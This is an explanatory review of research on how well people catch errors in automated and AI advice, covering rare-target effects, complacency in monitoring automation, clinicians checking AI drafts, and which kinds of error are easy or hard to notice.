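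Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner originally proposed that after many correct answers of "no target", people stop searching sooner and miss the few targets that do appear. Eye-tracking partly supports this explanation. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model that combines both ideas, with one threshold for calling an item a target and another for ending the search.

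But early stopping can't explain all the effect. The drivers saw every clip for the same third of a second, so they had little opportunity to stop early, and they still missed more hazards when hazards were rare. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too quickly, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest those people may have just waited before starting to search.

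Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the key for "no target" out of habit. To test this, they had 20 adults search for a tool among 3 to 18 everyday objects, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays contained a tool. Half of the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
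|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers initially made about as many mistakes as people who could not, but they then reversed most of their misses of the rarest targets. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct them. With only ten people per group, the study cannot support a conclusion that strong. Even after corrections, the miss rate was more than twice as high for rare targets as for common ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

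Later tests with harder images mostly suggest that haste is not the main cause. When Kosovicheva and colleagues let drivers change each answer, the drivers still missed 34% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 18% at 50%. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites other studies in which allowing corrections had only a marginal effect when the task was difficult. People can correct an answer only if they realise it was wrong, which is more likely with a hammer among toys than with a hazard glimpsed for a third of a second. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that haste explains misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in their experiment spent under three seconds on each display.

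People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence often explained little more. The researchers still conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect, too. Mind wandering also doesn't explain response speed well, because it made people slower to answer that there was no target, whereas low prevalence made them faster.

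These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies with the task. Haste is more likely to explain missed errors by a clerk who clicks "pay" every few seconds than by one who spends several minutes on each claim. A shifted criterion could cause either clerk to miss errors.

### From rare targets to rare AI errors

All of these experiments varied how often a target appeared in an image. Few, if any, published experiments vary how often an AI adviser is wrong and report what share of its errors people catch. The closest evidence comes from older research on complacency, in which people monitor automation of varying reliability. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common, but they were not checking an AI system's advice.

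*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* varies the accuracy of AI advice in a computer simulation. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% made the simulated nurses about 8 percentage points more likely to accept the advice. The share of wrong final decisions fell from 21–41%, depending on experience and task complexity, to 5–9%. Because the researchers built the link between accuracy and acceptance into the model, the results cannot show how many errors real nurses would catch.

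The claim that people catch a smaller share of AI errors when errors are rarer is therefore an inference. The argument about the best criterion supports it, because that argument applies to any uncertain judgement, not just judgements about images. But it applies only if people have some idea of how rare the errors are, and users of AI systems often get little information about that.

Feedback affects the size of this effect. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shifted more in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When Kosovicheva and colleagues withheld this feedback, drivers missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones, a difference that was not significant. The effect can occur without feedback, as it did in experiments by Fleck and Mitroff and by Dewis and colleagues, but Fleck and Mitroff told people before each set of displays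 whether targets would be common or rare. A clerk who rarely learns whether a payment was right may therefore show a weaker effect than laboratory volunteers, unless her employer has told her that the system is 99% reliable.

The effect can also reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. When blue patches became rare, people called more of the ambiguous patches blue. A clerk who hardly ever sees a real error might similarly start flagging trivial oddities. However, they note that withholding feedback has not reliably produced this reversal in search tasks. Nobody seems to have tested for the reversal with AI advice.

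Researchers could test the inference directly by adapting the mammography study. They would give every group the same faulty recommendations and vary only the number of correct ones, so that differences in difficulty could not explain the result. They would also have to count false alarms to tell a shifted criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

If the inference holds, experimenters who raise the error rate to save time will overestimate the share of errors people catch in ordinary use. An ideal observer who has a sensitivity of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad catches 72% of errors when 30% of recommendations are faulty, but only 17% when 2% are. Studies of very reliable systems would also have to be much longer. If 1% of recommendations are faulty and people notice about 10% of the errors, as this ideal observer does, each participant would have to see about 3,100 recommendations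 for 95% of participants to notice at least one error. If they noticed half of the errors, 598 recommendations would be enough.

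## How a run of correct recommendations affects checking

In most of the prevalence experiments, the evidence was already in front of people, but the clerk has to open a receipt to see hers. After a long run of correct recommendations, she may stop opening receipts, or open them without reading them closely. Most research on complacency, or checking too little, is about automation that monitors equipment or diagnoses faults.

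### Monitoring automation alongside other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the automation usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

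An earlier report on this experiment, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the design in more detail. Twenty-four adults worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, with 16 malfunctions in each. For some participants, the automation caught 14 malfunctions in every block. For others it caught nine in every block, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and nine. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also to deal with any malfunction the automation missed.

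In the first block, people using automation with constant reliability and people using automation with alternating reliability caught similar shares of its failures. In every later block, the alternating group caught significantly more. That group was catching over 80% after the fourth block, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved, but it still did worse than the alternating group.

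The effect appeared only when people had other work to do. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of a wider set of studies, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

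Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early impression of how good the automation is and stop revising that impression if the automation's performance never changes. Participants whose automation failed twice per block caught about the same share of failures as those whose automation failed seven times, so the experiment does not show that people catch a smaller share when failures are rarer. But it had only 24 people spread over four conditions, and could easily have failed to detect a difference between those two groups. The automation also failed often by the standards of a good AI system, since even the better version missed one malfunction in eight.

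In a similar simulation, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures rarer by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People with other tasks often missed the failure, and they missed it more often when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. A late failure follows a longer run of correct performance, but people are also more tired by then, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

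What people have heard about a system can also affect how they monitor it. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023), Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. People were more likely to catch the miss if their instructions had led them to expect low rather than high reliability at that point. The aid's actual record was the same in both cases, so an employer who tells clerks that a system is highly reliable may make them worse at catching its errors, even if the statement is true.

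### A wrong diagnosis after five or twenty correct ones

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment that is closer to AI advice, because people could accept or reject the automation's recommendation. In the experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid gave a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor. If the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair.

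To check a diagnosis, the student clicked on tank levels, flow rates or graphs, which then stayed visible for ten seconds each. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment in more detail and explains that two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

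All the students had trained for about four hours without the aid and passed a test on finding faults. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to always check its diagnosis before confirming it. They then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. In every group, the aid's last diagnosis was wrong, after either five or 20 correct ones. In two of the groups, the aid had also been wrong at the very start of the session.

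| Earlier experience of the aid | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. But only 11 students followed it in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper's chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.03, while Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05.

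The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one, although the researchers had expected it to. The study was too small to rule out such an effect. Among students who had never seen a failure, the share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 14 percentage points lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 37 points lower to 10 points higher. All the students had also seen the aid give only correct diagnoses in a short practice trial, so even the shorter run was longer than five. Twenty is also a short run for a good AI system, since a system with a 2% error rate makes an average of 49 correct recommendations between errors.

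The early failure was hard to overlook. If a student confirmed a wrong diagnosis, the alarm stayed red after the repair, and she had to keep controlling the equipment by hand until she ordered the correct repair. The clerk gets no such signal when she wrongly pays claim 7, so an early error might not make her more careful.

The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end of the session. The researchers hid the question among 17 others about the equipment. They analysed the ratings of the two groups that worked for four blocks. In the group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level.

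In the group with an early failure, trust was still much lower after five more correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the failure, and trust never reached the other group's level. Trust dropped again after the second failure, but less than after the first. The ratings give only a rough measure of these drops, because nobody rated the aid immediately after the early failure. Researchers disagree about whether a first error generally damages trust more than later ones.

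While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the other students. This gap lasted throughout the session, even as trust recovered. In this experiment, the run of 20 correct diagnoses raised trust but did not significantly reduce checking in either group. A longer session, or one without explicit instructions to check everything, might have given a different result.

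### Looking but not seeing

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped readings they needed, but five had opened all of them and still followed it. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings she had opened and what they had shown.

Four of those five students could not report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth remembered all the contradictory information but had followed the aid anyway, for no clear reason. Among the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

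Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A person looks at the information but pays too little attention to it to realise that it contradicts the advice. This is similar to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. The clerk would be looking without seeing if she opened the receipt for claim 7, glanced at $140 and clicked "pay" because she was expecting $410.

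In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Of 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

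The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis slowed down when they reached it, presumably because something did not fit, while those who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than they had with correct diagnoses. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time per reading before the failure, so their earlier speed could not have predicted who would miss the error.

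Manzey and colleagues doubt that these students saw the contradiction and explained it away, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly conflicted with the diagnosis. But the three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may have misread the value because the diagnosis led them to expect a normal one, or they may have barely registered it and later remembered what the diagnosis implied. Questions asked after the decision cannot show which of these explanations is right.

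Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed. A rule that the clerk must open every receipt would prevent only some commission errors. The share of people who make these errors also varies widely between studies. In two earlier experiments with a very similar task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so the 20.4% in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues is not a reliable estimate of how often people follow wrong advice in general.

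### When checking less is reasonable

Calling someone complacent implies that she should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not show that she should have. If failures are rare and other work is pressing, the best strategy may be to check only occasionally, and a person who follows it perfectly will still miss failures that occur between checks. They also objected to using the word to blame people. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

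In the gauge experiment, an uncorrected fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds and recognised every fault she saw would catch only half of them. When the automation missed two faults in a ten-minute block, she would have something to correct during only 20 of the 600 seconds. She would find nothing to correct on about 29 of every 30 glances, and each glance would take her eyes off the tasks the researchers had told her to concentrate on.

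Still, a sensible wish to save effort does not fully explain the results. People whose automation missed seven faults in each block had more reason to check than those whose automation missed two, but they did not catch a significantly larger share of the missed faults. People with alternating reliability caught far more failures than those with constant reliability, without doing worse at the joystick or fuel tasks. The constant group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely with little harm to their other tasks.

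The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose that a check costs c, that it reveals an error with probability d if there is one, and that acting on an error costs H. If p is the error rate, checking is worthwhile on average when

p × d × H > c

Opening a receipt takes the clerk 30 seconds, which costs her employer about 25 cents if she earns $30 an hour. If she would catch 90% of errors that way, and a typical error costs $270, as on claim 7, she should open every receipt if the error rate is above about 0.1%. If a typical error costs only $5, the threshold rises to 5.6%. At an error rate of 2%, she would be right to open none of them, even though she would miss every error that only a receipt could reveal. This calculation leaves out what she learns about the error rate by checking, which is a reason to open some receipts even below the threshold.

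The ideal criterion concerned when to flag a recommendation, while this formula concerns whether to gather more evidence first.

As Manzey and colleagues' earlier experiment went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they continued to open about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They also checked less completely when verifying a diagnosis took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91.1% when they also had to operate the equipment.

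It is hard to call even the 92.0% in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues complacent without a standard for how much checking is enough. Following a wrong diagnosis added a little over a minute to a student's work. If the aid is wrong once in 21 diagnoses, skipping every check adds an average of about three or four seconds per diagnosis, probably less than it takes to open and read two to four values. Judged by time alone, the students checked too much. But they had clear instructions to check every diagnosis, and a wrong repair on a real spacecraft could do far more harm than a minute's delay. By either of those standards, some of them checked too little.

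According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, some critics hold that a person is complacent only if she checks information less often than is optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define for someone supervising a complex system. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that effects attributed to complacency may often result from how people make decisions under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the computer aid.

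To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter therefore needs a standard for checking that does not depend on whether people caught the error. She could work out beforehand which checks are worth making, given the error rate, the harm an error does and the time a check takes, and make sure participants know enough to do the same. She would then log their checks of both correct and faulty recommendations. If people fell short of the standard when they had time to meet it, that would be evidence of complacency. To show that a run of correct recommendations caused the shortfall, she would also have to randomly assign people to runs of different lengths and find larger shortfalls after longer runs.

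### What clinicians say about checking generative AI

There is less direct evidence on how people check today's AI systems at work. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six used generative AI for clinical documentation at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, typically to draft referral letters and discharge summaries.

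These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to a patient's record. Thirty-six of the 56 had encountered at least one clinically relevant error. The questionnaire defined these as errors, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding, that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if nobody had corrected them.

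Users who put more trust in the accuracy of AI-generated text checked less of it. The correlation was −0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.53 to −0.06. Users who had encountered an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who had not. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.7 to 20.5 percentage points, so the true difference could be negligible or large.

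Both results fit the idea that correct recommendations build trust and reduce checking, while errors do the reverse. But the cause could also run the other way. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that people who check less may come to trust the AI more. Similarly, people who check more may find more errors. A doctor who never reads the drafts closely will hardly ever see a mistake, so she is likely to be counted as someone who checks little and has encountered no errors, whatever the AI's real error rate. Heavier users may also have seen more errors because they have produced more documents.

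The 70.3% is a self-reported estimate, and clinicians may overstate how carefully they check. Fewer than half of the staff invited returned the questionnaire. The figure also does not show that the remaining 30% of outputs went unchecked, because a doctor might skim a routine letter instead of reading it line by line. Stoiacovici and colleagues note that the survey cannot distinguish complacency from a sensible choice to concentrate on the drafts most likely to contain errors. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which drafts the clinicians checked closely, which contained errors, and how much harm those errors could have done.

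## Which errors people notice and which they overlook

A doctor who checks every line of an AI draft can still overlook an error. Whether people notice an error depends partly on how hard they look and how much evidence they want before they object, but some errors are also far easier to recognise than others.

### What makes an error visible

Suppose the expense system also writes a short summary of each claim, which the clerk approves before it goes to her manager. The table pairs errors that such a summary might contain. In each pair, she is more likely to notice the first.

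| What helps her notice | Easier to notice | Harder to notice |
|---|---|---|
| She could do the task alone | Three nights at $120 come to $480 | The company can reclaim the hotel tax, when in fact it can't |
| Contradicting information is on screen | Dinner for four, next to a receipt for two | Dinner for four, with the receipt one click away |
| The output looks odd | The stay ended on 31 June | The stay ended on 29 June, when it really ended on the 28th |
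| Something wrong is present | A minibar charge that is not on the receipt | No mention of a minibar charge that is on the receipt |

The clerk can multiply three by $120, so she can check the summary against her own answer. If she doesn't know the tax rules, she can only judge whether the sentence about hotel tax sounds right, and AI-written sentences usually do. People therefore tend to notice errors most easily on tasks where they need the AI least.

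When a contradiction is already on screen, a person doesn't have to decide to open a receipt to find it, but they still have to take it in. In the spacecraft experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some students opened readings that contradicted the automated diagnosis and still followed the diagnosis.

She can spot an odd output without a receipt because she knows June has 30 days. Fluent writing removes many clues of this kind. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that draft clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by automatic speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have caught so many partly because a misheard word often makes nonsense of its sentence. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually produce sentences that read well whether or not they are true.

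Omissions are hard to notice because the clerk has to check every line of the receipt against the summary, whereas she can find the invented minibar charge by checking only the items in the summary against the receipt. If the receipt has 30 lines and the summary mentions five of them, checking for omissions takes about six times as long, and nothing in the summary prompts her to do it. The review of speech tools also suggests that omissions are particularly difficult to identify, because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

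*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on both kinds of error. In this experiment in Seoul, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invention, and the least experienced one left it in.

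The researchers compared the AI's omissions with notes that the physicians had written without AI. In 21 of 36 cases, the physician had left out the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. It also means that a physician who leaves an omission in an AI draft may agree with it. The researchers checked the edited notes only for the invention, so the audit doesn't show how often people repair one kind of error compared with the other.

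Other doctors rated the notes without knowing how they had been written. Editing lowered the drafts' average score for completeness from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5 and raised their score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23. The physicians therefore probably cut more than they added, which could remove invented details but not restore omitted ones.

Records of edits don't reliably show which errors people overlook. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revised details such as names and medication doses. Errors in these details may be easy to notice, or the drafts may contain a lot of them. To find out which, a researcher has to know how many of these errors the clinicians left in.

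### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues chose the errors in their simulation, so they knew what the errors were. The study, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, involved 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

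Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 35% and 45% sent the draft unedited. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four errors.

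For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians failed to correct the error, and at most nine of them made no edits, so at least four changed something but left the error in. Counting every edit as a sign of noticing would therefore overestimate how many errors the physicians caught.

The misspelling and the outdated guidance are inaccuracies, while the other two errors are mainly omissions, because the replies lacked an urgent warning. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, and no error was missed more often. But physicians failed to correct the two inaccuracies in at least 26 of 40 cases and the two omissions in at most 30 of 40, so the miss rate for omissions was at most 10 percentage points higher. With two errors of each kind and 20 physicians, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The categories also overlap, since the reply about the child both left out a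 warning and gave a wrong explanation.

Two of the four things that make errors visible should have helped with the ketoacidosis error. Primary care physicians answer such messages without AI, and the message included the child's symptoms, which Medical Economics describes as textbook signs. But the reply was ordinary advice about stomach viruses that would have been correct for many other children, so nothing in it looked odd.

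Rarity can't explain much of this result. Four errors in 18 drafts is a rate of 22%, well above the 2% for the AI scribe and the 9% for Google's summaries. At 22%, an ideal observer with a sensitivity of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad would catch 65% of errors. She would catch only a third, as the physicians did, if her sensitivity were about 1.2. If she considered a miss ten times as bad as a needless correction, she would catch over 90% at any sensitivity, because she would change almost anything doubtful.

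The study is therefore better evidence that physicians miss errors that are hard to see than that they miss errors because the errors are rare. Some physicians may also have read too quickly, or wanted too much evidence before they changed a draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but the study can't test this because every physician saw the same mix of sound and faulty drafts. Every physician also worked with AI drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

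After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. A physician who catches a third of the four errors will notice an average of 1.3 faulty drafts out of 18, an apparent error rate of 7%.

### When the AI fails at something easy

The errors that people notice most easily can also make the system look worse than it is. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) had 33 people rate a simulated AI that looked for people near railway tracks. Each participant saw 48 sequences of ten pictures, each shown next to a copy in which red patches covered the people the AI had detected. Participants then rated how well the AI had done on a scale from 0 to 100.

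| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed people who were hard to see (plausible misses) | 66.2 |
| Missed people who were easy to see (implausible misses) | 53.9 |

Most of the drop in ratings came from the AI missing anyone at all. Ratings averaged only about 70 even when the missed people were barely visible, and they were another 12 points lower when the AI missed someone in plain sight.

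Participants could always check the original picture, so the study measures how people judge errors that are easy to find. The difference between the two kinds of miss would probably be larger in ordinary use, because people who can hardly see someone in the distance will often not realise that the AI has missed that person, and will have no reason to lower their rating.

The 12 points may also reflect more than how easy the people were to see. Müller points out that the hard-to-see people were often farther from the train, and so in less danger. In the implausible cases, the AI had often detected a person and then lost them, which may itself have seemed strange. Danger had the largest effect of anything in the experiment, even though the instructions had explained that the AI could only detect people, not judge risk. Plausible misses averaged 36.3 when the missed person was on the tracks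 just ahead of the train, and 81.9 when the person was far away and clear of the tracks.

A few errors also lowered ratings disproportionately. When the AI missed a clearly visible person in just two of the ten pictures, the sequence averaged only 64.3. For sequences with implausible misses, participants' ratings of individual pictures averaged 69.0, but their ratings of the whole sequences averaged 53.9. Difficult successes did not raise the AI's ratings, because participants tended to start from full marks and subtract points for errors. A system that does hard tasks well but occasionally fails at easy ones will score badly under this approach.

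Errors on easy tasks can also reduce trust in the system's work on hard ones. In a 2006 study that Müller cites, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it either missed targets or gave false alarms, either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones.

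In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials than did people whose aid had failed only on difficult ones. They also performed worse overall, having rejected advice on the trials where they most needed help.

As an explanation, Müller suggests that people use their own perception to infer what an AI can detect. If the aid can't find a target that is obvious to them, they assume it has little chance with a faint one. That would be a fair inference about a human assistant, but different things may be difficult for an AI. A clerk who sees "31 June" in a summary may start to doubt the system's advice on hotel tax, even though a system can be bad at dates and good at tax rules. Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling people specifically where an aid is weak, so that they can judge when it is likely to do better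 than they would. Their aid only detected targets, but Anthis and colleagues made a similar comparison with generative AI by placing errors on either simple or complex diagrams.

### Aid misses and aid false alarms

When an aid raises a false alarm, the person looks at what it flagged and may see that nothing is wrong. A miss gives her no reason to look where the error is.

Suppose again that the expense system recommends paying 16 of the 20 claims and holding four, with one error in each group. The clerk can find the wrong hold by checking only the four claims the system has already picked out, but to find the wrong payment she has to check the 16 it has cleared. She is also more likely to hear about the wrong hold later, because an employee whose taxi fare she refuses will probably complain, while one who receives $270 too much may keep quiet.

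This difference may explain why earlier studies often found that false alarms harmed people's trust and performance more than misses did. Müller notes that most of those studies used difficult detection tasks. People overlook many of an aid's misses in difficult tasks, so misses may have seemed less harmful partly because people didn't know about them. When Madhavan and colleagues had their aid fail on easy trials, misses and false alarms had similar effects.

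*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by making the two kinds of error equally salient. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid was either always right or right 70% of the time, and in some of the 70% conditions it was prone to either misses or false alarms, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers.

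Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid was prone to misses or false alarms. But in line with the research Patton reviewed, people followed alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on the absence of an alert more often when it was prone to false alarms.

The experiment supports but doesn't prove the idea that visibility caused the earlier difference in trust. None of the conditions that Yamani lists deliberately made one kind of error harder to see, and with 68 people the researchers could have missed a modest difference in trust. Yamani also calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high. At that rate, people encounter many errors of whichever kind the aid makes. With a system that errs once in 50 recommendations, a person might notice its only false alarm and none of its misses.

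People may consider one kind of error more serious than another even when they can see both. In Müller's second experiment, the AI sometimes highlighted an object, such as a safety vest, as a person. Participants gave these false alarms an average rating of 78.8, compared with 65.3 for plausible misses. When the person or object was clear of the tracks, they rated misses significantly lower than false alarms only if it was close to the train. Participants therefore seem to have rated misses lower because of the danger of hitting someone.

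A false alarm can also make a miss harder to notice. Müller describes an earlier fault detection experiment in which the AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a fault-free area at the same time. Together, the two errors hurt people's performance more than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because examining the highlighted area left people with less attention for the rest of the picture.

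### Explaining strange output away

Di Prisco and Dello Russo found in *Sensemaking and AI* (2026) that many people reject AI output that makes no sense, but some assume that the AI knows something they don't.

Their three studies used number puzzles. Participants first solved three puzzles in which the numbers kept rising. In the first two studies, the researchers told half of them that their third answer was wrong, whatever they had written. The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, ?, 28, ?. An easy solution is 20 and 36, which makes each number eight more than the one before. An AI tool with a stated accuracy of 70% suggested 40 and 36. Those numbers also fit a pattern, but it is much harder to find, and the sequence no longer rises throughout.

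In the second study, 50 students thought aloud as they worked. All of them remarked that something about the AI's suggestion did not make sense, but 11 accepted it anyway. Six of those 11 never found a reason for it, and seven spent all their remaining time trying to make sense of it and never considered another solution. One said afterwards, "I had to primarily focus on justifying the artificial intelligence's answer". Of the 39 who rejected the suggestion, 12 did so almost at once and 27 tried to explain it first.

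Accepting that suggestion was not an error, since a valid pattern existed. The third study divided 163 participants into four groups and gave one group a suggestion of 48 and 36, which fits no pattern. In that group, 65% answered correctly, compared with 89.7% of people who received no suggestion. People in that group also took longer, 118 seconds on average compared with 75, so many of them had probably noticed something strange.

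Some of the wrong answers were arithmetic slips, so not everyone who answered incorrectly had followed the AI. The evidence on blind acceptance, which means accepting a suggestion without being able to explain it, is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The odds of blind acceptance were three times as high for the impossible suggestion as for an ordinary one, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.9 to 9.5. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as personality and trust in AI.

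Self-doubt seems to make people more willing to explain away strange output. In the first study, 93 people saw the suggestion of 40 and 36. Being told their previous answer was wrong roughly tripled the odds that they accepted the suggestion, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.1. Those told they were right were more likely to dismiss it without much thought. Everyone in the third study had just been told they were wrong, so its results may overstate how often confident people accept an impossible answer.

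Manzey and colleagues doubted that their students had explained contradictions away, but those students had clear readings to rely on. A number puzzle, by contrast, can have a hidden solution, so a strange answer might be a clever one. Similarly, an unfamiliar claim about hotel tax could be a mistake or a rule the clerk has never heard of. The date 31 June is harder for her to explain away because June has only 30 days.

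## How to measure whether a participant noticed an error

All 50 students who thought aloud while working on the number puzzle remarked that the AI's suggestion looked odd, and 11 of them accepted it anyway. An experimenter who had recorded only their answers would have concluded that those 11 noticed nothing odd. Experimenters have several other ways to find out what people noticed, but some of these methods make people more suspicious.

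| Measure | What it misses | Does it prompt suspicion? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she overrides the advice | Errors she notices but lets through | No, because deciding is already her job |
| A "this is wrong" button | Errors she notices but doesn't bother to report | Somewhat, because the button implies that there are errors |
| A rating of correctness after each item | Doubts too weak to pass the researcher's cut-off | Yes, on every item |
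| A log of what she opened and for how long | Whether she took in what she saw | No, unless she knows about the log |
| Questions at the end | Errors she noticed and forgot | Not during the task, but the question can create doubts afterwards |

### Overriding the advice

Overrides are the easiest measure to collect, since most studies record decisions anyway. Their main weakness is that people often disagree with advice for reasons other than noticing an error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) corrects for this with a control group that decides without AI. For each case, it calculates what share of the control group answered differently from the AI, which is the most that the advice could change. It then calculates how much of that disagreement disappeared when people saw the advice.

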